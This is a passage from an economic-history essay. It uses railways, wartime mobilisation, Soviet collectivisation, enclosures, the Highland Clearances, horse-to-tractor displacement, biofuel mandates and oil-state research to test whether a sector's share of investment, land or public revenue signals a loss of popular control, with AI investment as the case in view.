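The companies' power lasted much longer. Many farmers could send their grain by only one railway, which could therefore charge them high rates. Several Midwestern states capped railway rates in the early 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld their right to do so in 1877, but in 1886 it ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed state lines. The next year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways, but the Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set rates. Congress gave it that power in 1906, 35 years after the railways' share of GNP had peaked.

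The railways' share of investment fell during the decades when farmers were fighting them over prices. Their power came from owning what they had already built, but the share measured only how fast they were building. Anyone who tracked only the investment share would have thought the railways' power was fading.

### The telecoms bust

American telecoms companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the peak at 1.2% of GDP. A broader category that also includes computers and software reached 4.6% of GDP in late 2000, according to Fox, so the measured size of the boom depends heavily on what it includes.

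Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, but companies and their lenders decided how much fibre-optic cable to lay. The companies laid far too much, and in 2002 only 2.7% of it was in use. Households lost money on shares and in pension funds, and many telecoms workers lost their jobs.

The telecoms boom ended without legislation when lenders stopped lending, several large companies went bankrupt, and investment collapsed. Slok calls the recession that followed the mildest since the war. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and the recession that accompanied this fall was severe. Data centre investment is rising faster as a share of GDP than either telecoms or housing investment did, and Slok warns that it could fall at a similar pace if demand for AI is weaker than expected.

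Investors can therefore reverse an allocation within a few years, but most households have no say in the timing. The reversal was also easier to bear because the cables remained useful. Other companies bought many of them cheaply, and people still use them. Fox doubts that AI chips bought in 2025 will be of much use after a decade.

### American mobilisation in the Second World War

Tunguz's table puts American spending on the war at 37.8% of GDP in 1944. That percentage is reasonable, but the table's inputs contain mistakes. It lists $63 billion of spending and a GDP of $175 billion, which give 36%. The GDP figure must also be too low, since FRED's *Average of GDP and GDI*, an official series, was already $204 billion in 1943. The 37.8% probably comes from federal budget tables, which show about $79 billion of defence spending in the 1944 fiscal year.

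The federal government made the main decisions. Its War Production Board stopped civilian car production in early 1942 and divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium between military and civilian uses. The government also paid for around two thirds of the new factories and equipment that manufacturers needed for the war.

Households could buy only limited amounts of petrol, tyres, sugar, meat and shoes. With so little to spend money on, they saved about a quarter of their after-tax income. The armed forces conscripted around ten million men.

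Defence rose from about 2% of output to 38%, but the economy grew so fast that this didn't greatly reduce the total left for civilian consumption and other uses. Output excluding defence was worth about $100 billion in 1940 and $130 billion in the 1944 fiscal year, and inflation accounts for most or all of the difference. Official figures may understate civilian losses, since they don't fully capture shortages and falling quality.

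After the war, the government gave the resources back quickly. It ended petrol rationing the day after announcing Japan's surrender and closed the War Production Board within three months. Defence spending fell from $83 billion in the 1945 fiscal year to $13 billion in 1947, or from well over a third of GDP to about 5%. Companies bought or leased many of the government's factories and went back to making civilian goods.

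Several features of the mobilisation made this easier. Congress had put time limits on many of the emergency powers. The government was the only customer for tanks and bombers, so it could cancel its orders. Voters wanted cars and houses and had the savings to pay for them. Soldiers who thought the army was sending them home too slowly held mass protests in January 1946, and the army needed their cooperation.

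After the Second World War, Americans regained most of their control over what the economy produced, but the federal government remained larger and more powerful than before the war. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about four million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and most workers continued to pay it after the war. Defence spending rose again to around 14% of GDP during the Korean War.

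### Soviet industrialisation

The Soviet Union began its first Five-Year Plan in October 1928. Investment rose from about a tenth of national output in 1928 to nearly a quarter in 1937, according to Western estimates, most of which build on the work of the economist Abram Bergson. The 1937 share is considerably higher if output is valued at 1928 prices, because machines became much cheaper relative to food between those years.

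Joseph Stalin and a small group of party leaders set the targets. About four fifths of the population lived in the countryside, and the leaders wanted grain from there to feed the growing cities and pay for foreign machinery. The state took 10.8 million tonnes of grain in 1928, about 15% of the official harvest. In 1931 it took 22.8 million tonnes, a third of that year's smaller harvest.

To make this possible, officials forced peasants to give up their land, animals and tools to collective farms. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the number of horses in the country fell by half between 1928 and 1933. The famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people. Under an internal passport system that began in December 1932, most collective farmers received no passport and legally needed permission to move to a city.

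Peasants lost control of what they produced and millions of them starved, but the net flow of goods between the countryside and the cities did not clearly show this. In the 1960s the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov found that agriculture's net contribution to the rest of the economy had hardly risen during the first five-year plan. The state was taking more grain, but it also had to send tractors to replace horses that had died. Much of the extra investment seems to have come from city workers, whose real wages fell sharply.

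Historians also disagree about whether average consumption was higher in the late 1930s than in 1928, since millions of peasants had moved to better-paid city jobs. Even if it was higher, people could not legally vote out the leadership or choose a different plan.

Later governments softened this system but kept it for decades. After Stalin died in 1953, they raised the prices they paid farmers, but they didn't routinely give collective farmers passports until the 1970s. Most collective farms survived until the Soviet Union collapsed.

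### What the share misses

In these cases, a larger share did not consistently mean a greater loss of control. The American war effort took the largest share, but Americans reversed most of it in two years, while Soviet peasants lived for decades with the effects of a smaller share. American railways took a smaller share still, yet farmers and their representatives needed more than 30 years to get effective limits on railway rates. Britain's railways took at least as large a share as America's, but the best-known harm was to people who had chosen to invest.

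High investment doesn't require repression, either. Japan invested more than a third of its GDP around 1970, probably a larger share than the Soviet Union did in 1937. Japanese household incomes were rising fast at the time, and voters could change their government.

The inference can also get cause and effect backwards. In the Soviet Union, people lost control before the rise in investment. The party had banned its rivals years earlier, and officials were already seizing grain in early 1928, before the first five-year plan began. The leadership could raise investment so much because people had no means of refusing. A rising investment share would therefore have been a late sign of a loss of control that was already visible in politics.

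Three other factors seem to explain the outcomes better than size. One is whether people outside the sector could refuse or stop it, as American voters could and Soviet peasants could not. Another is whether the arrangement had an end date. The last is whether the spending left someone in control of something others could not do without, such as the only railway to a farming town. Five famous cases can't prove this, and other historians might choose different ones.

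By these tests, the AI buildout partly resembles both the telecoms boom and the railways. Servers wear out quickly, and investors can stop paying for new ones. But Virginia's tax exemptions for data centres can run until 2050, and a few companies own most of the largest sites. If other businesses came to depend on those companies' AI systems, the companies could keep power like that of the railways long after their share of investment had fallen.

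The comparison with AI has a more basic limit, because all of these sectors needed human workers. Railway workers stopped much of America's freight traffic in the strike of 1877. During the Second World War, American unemployment fell from about 14% to 1%, which put workers in a strong bargaining position, and more than four million of them went on strike in 1946. Even Stalin's government had to make some concessions to the peasants whose work it needed, allowing them small private plots and, from 1932, legal markets for some of their produce.

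The Soviet case shows that an economy's need for workers does not guarantee them any control, because a state can force them to work. But that need gave people some leverage in every episode, and it helped Americans take back the largest share of resources diverted in any of them. An AI sector that could build, run and repair itself would not depend on people in this way, so the speed of America's return to a peacetime economy may be a poor guide to how easily people could take resources back from AI.

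## Earlier shifts of farmland to sheep, horses and biofuel

During the Second World War, the American economy grew enough to supply an army without greatly reducing what was left for households. The supply of farmland is closer to fixed, so when one use gets more of it, others usually get less. Landowners have several times moved land from feeding people to more profitable uses. These cases show who lost out, and whether land-use figures, prices or the law changed first.

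### Sheep and the open fields

In much of medieval England, villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and shared rights to graze animals and gather fuel on common land. Enclosure replaced this with compact farms whose owners could keep everyone else out. The first large wave, beginning in the 1460s, mostly turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Thomas More wrote in *Utopia* of sheep eating up men. According to Tudor Times' *The English Wool Trade*, an act under Henry VII required landlords to maintain the buildings needed for crop farming, but it had little effect. A 1514 proclamation ordered that land ploughed at the start of his reign be returned to crops.

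Historians disagree about whether sheep farming emptied the villages. Maurice Beresford and Ian Blanchard argued that the villages had emptied first. England's population had fallen drastically since the Black Death of 1348, and landlords who could not find tenants for their ploughland leased it to a single sheep farmer. Munro (2007), in *Late-Medieval Agriculture*, accepts much of this but thinks it doesn't explain why landlords chose sheep, or why they waited until the 1460s. Munro argues that English cloth exports began an 80-year boom in that decade, and that wool rose in value relative to grain until about 1515. Sheep also needed little labour, which had become expensive.

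The price evidence is thin. The usual wool prices come from Durham and the wheat prices from Exeter, both far from the Midland villages where landlords were enclosing. But if Beresford and Blanchard are even partly right, the share of land under sheep grew partly because there were fewer people. Munro adds that enclosure probably drove out many of the tenants who remained.

### Enclosure by act of Parliament

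A later wave of enclosure owed less to sheep than to a change in procedure. Landowners had once needed unanimous agreement to enclose a whole parish. In the 18th century, Parliament began to let the owners of about three quarters of the land, by value, overrule the rest, so a few large owners could outvote many small ones. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts between 1750 and 1830, in a country of about 15,000 parishes. Less than a tenth of the population could vote for members of Parliament.

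*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how enclosure worked. The petitioners posted a notice on the church door on three summer Sundays. If Parliament approved, commissioners heard claims, divided the land and laid out new roads. The owners shared the cost, which averaged at least £12 an acre. A farmer with 20 acres owed about £240, nearly five years' income, and some had to sell their land. Villagers who had used the commons only by custom could find it hard to prove a right to compensation. In Barton-upon-Humber, three families owned 63% of the parish after enclosure.

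Karl Marx called enclosure robbery, and the historian E. P. Thompson called it "a plain enough case of class robbery". Most scholars now think the commissioners who carried it out were honest and careful. The outcome may still have been unfair, because the commissioners could respect every recognised property right and leave people without recognised rights worse off.

Economic historians have also argued for decades about whether enclosure produced more food. Arthur Young, an agricultural writer of the time, put the gain in wheat yields at about 50%. Robert Allen compared enclosed parishes with open ones and found a gain of only 1.9%. Heldring and colleagues object that many of the supposedly open parishes had already enclosed much of their land privately, so they had little left to gain. Committees made up mostly of local members of Parliament judged petitions for enclosure acts, and some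 were stricter than others. Heldring and colleagues therefore used the approval rate in the nearest 350 parishes as a factor that affected a parish's chance of getting an act but not its harvests. They estimate that an act raised wheat yields by 45%.

The 45% estimate applies to parishes whose choice to enclose depended on the odds of approval. For the average parish, Heldring and colleagues find an effect 75–78% smaller, or roughly 10%. The 45% estimate also has a wide margin of error, from under 10% to over 80%. Enclosure probably raised yields, but by much less than 45% in a typical parish.

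The same method shows a rise of 0.22 in the Gini coefficient of landholding, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The average was 0.74. The Cato Institute (2023) cites a simpler comparison from research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% in parishes after enclosure and did not change in unenclosed parishes.

The effect on population is less clear. An earlier draft, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), listed significantly lower population density among its main results, while the 2024 version emphasises migration. People who left enclosed parishes were more likely than other migrants to move to industrial areas, mainly because their parishes were closer to those areas, but they were no more likely to work in manufacturing. This gives only limited support to Marx's argument that enclosure created a workforce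 for the factories.

### The Highland Clearances

Most small tenants in the Scottish Highlands had no lease and held their land from year to year. Many other people rented from those tenants and paid the landlord nothing directly. Landlords could remove both groups without an act of Parliament, and Devine (1987) writes that they needed only a writ from the local sheriff court.

Sheep farming earned landlords far more than small tenants did. Rents on the Glengarry estate rose from £732 a year in 1768 to £4,184 in 1802 (Cameron 2015, *The Highland Clearances*). The estate carried out its first large removal of tenants in 1786–88, and by 1796 the area had over 60,000 sheep. In the county of Sutherland, landlords moved between 8,000 and 10,000 people from the inland valleys to the coast in the early 19th century. Devine reports that sheep numbers there rose from about 15,000 in 1811 to 130,000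 in 1820. At the customary one shepherd per 600 sheep, 130,000 sheep needed only about 220 shepherds.

The sheep counts are rough. The Spectator Australia's *Were the Highland Clearances really a byword for infamy* (2018) quotes later figures from Devine, in which Sutherland had 21,000 sheep in 1808, up from 7,840 in 1790. The two series can't both be right unless the flock shrank just before its fastest growth. But in both series, most of the increase came during the main evictions, so people watching sheep numbers would have had little time to react.

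Population figures would have been misleading, because the population grew while landlords were displacing families. The four main Highland counties had 193,000 people in 1755 and 310,000 in 1831, and even Sutherland's population grew by almost a quarter. Landlords at first wanted to keep people on their estates because kelp was very profitable. Workers made it by burning seaweed, and it supplied alkali for soap and glass. The industry employed at least 25,000 people in the western Highlands and islands by 1815. Landlords put displaced families on coastal plots too small to support them, so that they had to take this work, and in 1803 successfully lobbied for a law that made emigration more expensive.

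The price of kelp then fell from about £10 a ton in 1810 to under £4 in 1828, as wartime protection from imports ended and factory-made chemicals replaced it. Landlords who had tried to prevent emigration began to pay for it, sometimes giving tenants a choice between eviction alone and eviction with a ticket to Canada or Australia. These removals peaked during the potato famine of 1846–56, when landlords also feared having to pay for poor relief.

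Historians dispute how much of the emigration was forced. Nearly 30,000 Highlanders left for North America in the peaceful years between 1763 and 1815, when landlords still opposed emigration. J. M. Bumsted called this a "people's clearance" because he thought tenants chose to leave rather than accept their landlords' plans, while others think they left out of fear of those plans. The Highlands were also very poor before the sheep came. Dublin Review of Books' *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* quotes Eric Richards's view that the clearances were one of many attempted "solutions" to supporting a population on infertile land. Poverty after the evictions is therefore weak evidence of how much harm they did, but tenants clearly had no say in them.

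Parliament gave crofters, the Highland smallholders, secure tenure in 1886, a century after tenants at Glengarry had lost their land. It did so only after crofters gained political power. Many of them got the vote in 1884, and they also protested and refused to pay rent. Later laws allowed some of the cleared land to be resettled.

### Horses and tractors

In the United States, machines had the opposite effect, freeing farmland that had been used to feed horses and mules. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) uses US Department of Agriculture figures to measure this land. A mature farm horse ate the yearly output of about three acres of cropland. Between 1880 and 1920, work animals on farms ate the output of about 22% of all harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines ate another 5%. The area used to feed horses and mules peaked at 93 million acres in 1915 and had fallen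 to 5 million by 1960.

| Year | Cropland feeding horses and mules (million acres) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 93 | – |
| 1920 | – | 11% |
| 1930 | 65 | 40% |
| 1940 | – | 65% |
| 1960 | 5 | 97% |

The number of horses and mules on farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. Farmers used the cropland that had grown feed for these animals, and most of another 80 million acres of pasture, to produce food and fibre for people. The extra output almost certainly lowered food prices, which helped consumers and hurt farmers between the wars. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had also reduced the need for farm workers by at least 1.7 million.

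Because tractors burned fuel from oil wells, a measure of the share of cropland going to them would have stayed at roughly zero while they replaced about 23 million animals.

The horse market showed the shift to tractors much earlier than cropland use did. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a mature horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q". A lasting 10% fall in this ratio led breeders to cut the number of foals, relative to all horses, by about 7–9%. By the mid-1920s, farmers spent most of their money for new pulling power on tractors, and horses supplied only 15–30% of the new capacity. But feeding horses and mules in 1930 still took 70% as much cropland as at the peak, because horses live a long time and farmers kept the ones they had.

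Horse prices fell even where tractors were rare. In one group of southern states, including Alabama and Tennessee, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 because the market was national and farmers elsewhere needed fewer horses. The low prices were a sign of the shift to tractors, but they also slowed it in the South by making tractors less attractive.

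### People as horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that human workers might go the way of horses. In this analogy, AI is the tractor. Horses had fared well under earlier technology. Railways, for example, gave them more work hauling goods to and from stations. But once engines could do nearly everything horses did, no wage was low enough to save their jobs, because a horse whose work is worth less than its feed costs its owner money. In Korinek's models, people likewise have a minimum need that their wages might not cover.

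The analogy is flawed mainly because horses owned nothing and could not vote. The 93 million acres belonged to people, who used them for something else as soon as that was profitable. If horses had owned the land, they could have stopped working and lived on its produce or rent. People own land, houses and shares, and in democracies those who own little can vote to tax large owners.

People also controlled how many horses there were. When tractors arrived, owners mostly stopped breeding replacements rather than sending their horses to slaughter. Of the farm horses and mules that disappeared in 1940, only about 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The United States still had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, nearly all kept for recreation. If people lost both their economic value and their property, they might survive in a similar way, but only for as long as those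 in control wanted them.

The objection about property and votes is strong for citizens of a democracy who own assets, but weaker for people who have neither assets nor a vote. The Highland tenants of 1820 widely believed they had a right to the land, but the law treated them much as if they owned nothing. The difference between people and horses in this analogy therefore depends partly on institutions that could weaken.

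### Maize for fuel

Tractors and cars had moved the supply of fuel from farms to oil wells, and biofuel moved part of it back. According to US Department of Agriculture figures, ethanol plants used about 6% of the American maize crop in 2000 and around 40% in the early 2010s, though roughly a third of the maize they used returned to farms as animal feed. Ethanol's share of the crop has since fallen to roughly a third as harvests have grown. At the peak, maize for ethanol took up about 35 million acres, without subtracting for the returned feed. That was less than half of the area horses and mules had needed in 1915.

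US government policy drove much of the shift to biofuel. A 2005 law required fuel suppliers to use 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012. A 2007 law raised the requirement and, from 2015, let maize ethanol count for up to about 15 billion gallons of it a year.

Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated how the 2009 requirement affected the prices of the four main staple crops, maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. Ordinary price data rarely show whether a price rose because people wanted more or because farmers grew less, so they used harvests that were unusually good or bad, mostly because of weather. A bad harvest shows how much buyers cut back when food is scarce. It also runs down stocks and raises expected prices, so the next year's planting shows how farmers respond. They estimated that the requirement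 raised prices by about 20% if a third of the crop used for fuel was recovered as animal feed. The estimate without that feed was 30% in an earlier version, Roberts and Schlenker (2010).

The effect is so large because demand and supply respond little to price. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012), a related draft, puts the elasticity of demand at −0.05 and that of supply at 0.11. If the price rises by 10%, buyers consume 0.5% less and farmers produce 1.1% more. If ethanol takes 5% of the world's calories from the four crops, the price has to rise by 5 ÷ (0.05 + 0.11), or about 31%, for lower consumption and higher production to fill the gap. Farmers then produce 3.4% more and other users consume 1.6% less. If a third of the calories return as feed, the gap is only 3.3% and the price rises by 21%.

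Diverting a modest share of the crop to biofuel therefore raised prices sharply, even though the total amount of food hardly fell. Farmers and landowners gained, while poor families were hurt most because they spend a large part of their income on staples. Most of these families lived outside the United States and could not vote on the policy.

Roberts and Tran (2012) attribute only 11–30% of the rise in food prices between 2005 and 2011 to the mandate. Refiners would have bought some ethanol even without it, because oil was expensive and they needed a replacement for another fuel additive. Before the rise, the inflation-adjusted price of a basic diet had generally fallen since 1915, according to NBER's *Agricultural Commodities and the U.S. Ethanol Mandate* (2010).

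Congress could repeal the biofuel mandate at any time, and the Environmental Protection Agency can suspend it. During the drought of 2012, several state governors asked the agency to suspend it, and the agency refused. People kept the legal power to reverse this use of land, but politicians had a reason not to, because farmers and companies had come to depend on it.

### What to record besides area

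The cases differ in what changed first.

| Case | Land share and loss of position | Did prices move first? | Who held title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tudor sheep pasture | Many villages had probably shrunk before pasture spread | Probably, wool against grain | Mostly landlords |
| Parliamentary enclosure | Small owners and commoners lost out through the act itself | Not in local rents | Private owners, large and small |
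| Highland Clearances | Tenants lacked security before the sheep came | Probably, through demand for wool | Landlords |
| American horses | Horses lost their value before their share of land fell much | Yes | Farmers and other landowners |
| Maize ethanol | Food buyers lost out as the share rose | No, the law came first | Farmers and other landowners |

Changes in the share of land did not give a clear warning well before people, or horses, lost their position in any of these cases. Prices gave better warning, but not always. Heldring and colleagues found that enclosure raised rents on charity-owned land by about a quarter, but in the decades before an enclosure act, those rents had moved no differently from rents on other land in the same county. A petition for enclosure posted on the church door would have been a better warning. For data centres, the equivalents are applications for planning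 permission and grid connections, together with the rules on who can refuse them. The concentration of ownership also matters, because enclosure could transform it even where the fields went on growing wheat.

The example of the early sheep pastures suggests recording how land was previously used. A data centre on an abandoned industrial site displaces less than one of the same size on a working farm, though both add the same number of acres to the total.

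The Clearances suggest two other measures. One is security of tenure, or how easily an owner can remove the people who depend on a resource. The other is how much the owner still earns from those people's work. Kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, two decades before the worst of the forced emigration, while the population was still growing. Population could look healthy until owners no longer needed the people, as total human consumption could today.

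The closest human equivalent of "Dobbin's q" would be an occupation's wage compared with the cost of living and of training for the job. A drop in the number of people training for a job would correspond to the fall in horse breeding. AI's share of new investment in a type of work would also change sooner than its share of existing work. These measures could give false alarms, since wages and enrolments also fall in ordinary recessions, and horse breeding recovered somewhat in the 1930s.

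For biofuel, the most useful things to record alongside its share are the price of food relative to poor households' incomes and the rule that sets the share. If a buyer must take a fixed amount at any price, other buyers have to make the entire cut when supply falls. A tracker of AI's electricity or water use could therefore record how much of that use has to stop when supplies run short.

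## Oil income and democracy across countries

Oil allows a larger test than sheep, railways and war economies, which provide only a handful of cases. Dozens of countries depend on oil to very different degrees, and political scientists score nearly every country's democracy each year. Research on oil is the closest thing to a statistical test of whether one sector's share of an economy predicts a loss of popular control.

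### The rentier state

A rentier state is a country whose government lives mainly on rent from a resource, usually oil, rather than on taxes. A government that relies on taxes needs people to work, earn and pay, and taxpayers can ask for something in return. Many historians think parliaments grew in England and France because kings wanted money and the people who had it wanted a say in how the kings spent it. A ruler with enough oil money can avoid this bargain by taxing people lightly or not at all. The ruler can also buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and pay for a stronger security force in case that fails.

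Not everyone who studies the Middle East accepts this. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) quotes John Waterbury's view that heavy taxes in the region have led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They point out that states have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and attribute public education and voting rights partly to that need. They cite rentier states as a precedent for the worry that governments relying on taxes on AI profits would listen less to citizens.

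Drago and Laine (2025) base their essay series, *The intelligence curse*, on a comparison with oil states. They argue that AI is more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and governments control it, and its owners can earn money without many people. They expect AI to weaken governments' incentives more than oil does, because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out. They suggest watching for a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of public revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

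Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use the same argument to support a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.) They want the tax passed before governments lose their incentive to pass one. But a token tax would make governments more dependent on AI for revenue. Irwin and colleagues would charge it only on sales to final consumers, which reduces the problem because governments would still need people who could afford AI services.

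### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross measured oil dependence by the value of a country's oil, gas and coal exports as a percentage of GDP, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how a country chooses its leaders and what limits they face. The comparison adjusted for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been five years earlier.

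For each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports, a country's democracy score was about 0.035 points lower five years later. For a country with fuel exports of 45% of GDP, roughly the level of Kuwait or Nigeria in the 1990s, this comes to about 1.5 points. A difference of one standard deviation (14 percentage points of GDP) comes to half a point. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the rentier argument, because most income from farming goes to the many people it employs rather than to the state.

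In Ross's model, the same oil income reduces democracy more in a poor country than in a richer one. New oil exports of $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income was $800 per person before the exports began, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. The effects differ because oil would make up over a third of the poorer country's enlarged economy but only about 6% of the richer one's.

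Much of the effect comes from the Arabian Peninsula. When Ross allowed for the possibility that its seven states were undemocratic for other reasons, the oil effect shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, however, cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their peers. Dunning attributes this to the rich having less to fear from voters when the government could spend oil money instead of taxing them.

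Ross also tested the individual steps of the rentier argument. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes were more democratic, but adding taxes to the model reduced the effect of oil by only 17%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. Taxation seems to explain only a small part of the link between oil and dictatorship. The effect of taxation also faded within two or three years. The tax measure is poorly suited to AI because it counts taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages.

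### The dispute over two centuries of data

Ross acknowledged in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he looked only at changes within each country. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison to challenge his finding. With data going back to 1800, they found no evidence that oil or minerals made countries less democratic. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied heavily on resources, only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Nineteen tended to be more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

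Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that oil had become harmful to democracy only recently. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Four countries did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then most oil-exporting developing countries nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

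The table gives the average chance that a country would become a democracy in any one year. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person.

| Period | Little or no oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country's chance of becoming a democracy within the 22 years after 1980 would be about 56% without oil and 29% with it. The rate for oil producers hardly changed, while the rate for other countries more than doubled. Oil seems to have helped dictators stay in power during the 1980s and 1990s, when many others lost power as their countries democratised.

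Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, but in their main model oil's harm to democracy is statistically clear only if they assume that its effect changed in 1982 or later. Oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, which would have enriched many governments even without nationalisation.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the change. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers the democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Even in authoritarian oil states after 1984, oil is estimated to explain only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores over time. Oil income would therefore be a poor predictor of how democracy will change in any one country, even if its average effect is real.

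### Why the two methods can disagree

Comparing countries with each other can give the opposite answer from following one country over time, because each method leaves something out. Suppose three imaginary countries have these democracy scores out of 100.

| Country | Score in 1970 | Score in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| A, no oil | 30 | 70 |
| B, oil from 1975 | 30 | 40 |
| C, oil from 1975 | 10 | 50 |

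C, the oil country, was already 20 points behind A before it had any oil, perhaps because of its colonial history. The two have gained equally since then, so C still scored 20 points lower in 2000. Someone who compares them only in that year may mistakenly blame the oil.

B's score rises by 10 points after the oil arrives, while A's rises by 40 over the same period. If B would otherwise have gained as much as A, oil reduced its gain by 30 points. Someone who follows only B will see its score rise and may conclude that oil is harmless.

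The solution is to compare changes in oil countries with changes in similar countries without oil. Andersen and Ross criticise Haber and Menaldo for leaving out this comparison in about half of their study, where they examined countries one at a time. The criticism applies less to the other half, where Haber and Menaldo allowed for worldwide trends and sometimes compared oil countries with their neighbours. The main objection to that half is that they assumed oil had the same effect for two centuries.

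This comparison would be harder to make for AI's share, because it requires similar countries without much AI, and there may be few of those if AI spreads everywhere at once.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its GDP in 1995, more than twice the share in Indonesia, which was then a dictatorship. Based on Ross's average effect, Norway's score would have fallen by almost half a point on the 10-point scale, but it remained a full democracy. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and had an honest civil service, reliable courts and a critical press before it found oil. It saves much of its oil income in a fund worth over $300,000 per Norwegian, and elected politicians decide how much to spend. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies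 beforehand did not.

Norway alone can't prove that good institutions are enough to protect democracy in a country with oil income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Drago and Laine's essays, one reader objects that Norway and the Congo, which writers often contrast, differ in too many other ways. Norway's government has also always needed taxpayers, since oil provides less than a third of its revenue. Either its older institutions or its continued reliance on taxes may have protected its democracy.

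Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog note that both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, under autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt.

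Oman's record makes it hard to believe Irwin and colleagues' claim that most citizens of states such as Oman live in abject poverty. Omanis got much better public services but could not vote out the sultan. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may be well off but have little say.

Andersen and Ross also note that other studies have found that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. This is a serious problem for applying the research to the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. Evidence that oil stops people from gaining control of their government is only weak evidence that AI would take control away from people who already have it.

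### Which measure of oil dependence to use

Fuel exports can be a high share of GDP because the rest of the economy is weak. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and the rest of the economy produces $10 billion in the first and $90 billion in the second. Oil exports are then 50% of GDP in the first and 10% in the second. A ruler who ruins the rest of the economy raises this share without exporting more oil, so a high share can be a result of bad government as well as a cause. Andersen and Ross therefore prefer oil income per person, the value of oil and gas production divided by the population.

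Neither measure shows who gets the money. A hypothetical country of 10 million people has a GDP of $50 billion. It produces $20 billion of oil and exports $15 billion of it, and its total exports are $20 billion. Oil profits are $10 billion, and the government collects another $5 billion from ordinary taxes. The government then nationalises the industry, raising its share of the profits from 50% to 98%.

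| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports as a share of GDP | 30% | 30% |
| Oil's share of exports | 75% | 75% |
| Oil income per person | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Oil's share of government revenue | 50% | 66% |

Only oil's share of government revenue changes. A resource's share of government revenue can also be much higher than its share of the economy. *The Intelligence Curse*, in a reply to critics, quotes the sociologist Miguel Centeno's figures for Chile around 1900, when nitrate and iodine made up 14% of GDP but half of the government's revenue.

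The share of government revenue that comes from resources is the measure closest to the rentier argument, but the statistical evidence based on it is weak. Haber and Menaldo could collect it for only 18 countries. Andersen and Ross find that its effect on democracy became significantly less favourable after 1980, but their figures imply that the effect went from positive to roughly zero. In their model with a five-year lag, each extra percentage point of revenue from resources goes with a democracy score (out of 100) that is 0.18 points higher before 1980 and 0.01 points lower afterwards. They consider these tests less informative than those using oil income per person, partly because a share of revenue doesn't show how much money a ruler can spend on supporters.

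### AI's share of public revenue

The case for tracking AI's share of public revenue therefore rests more on the logic of the rentier argument than on statistics. A government that got half of its money from AI companies would have a strong reason to protect them and less reason to care whether its citizens had well-paid work, even if data centres used only 5% of the country's electricity. If data centres used 20% of the electricity but the government relied on taxes on wages, it would still need people to work. AI's share of public revenue may matter more than its shares of energy and land, because those can't be used to tell these situations apart.

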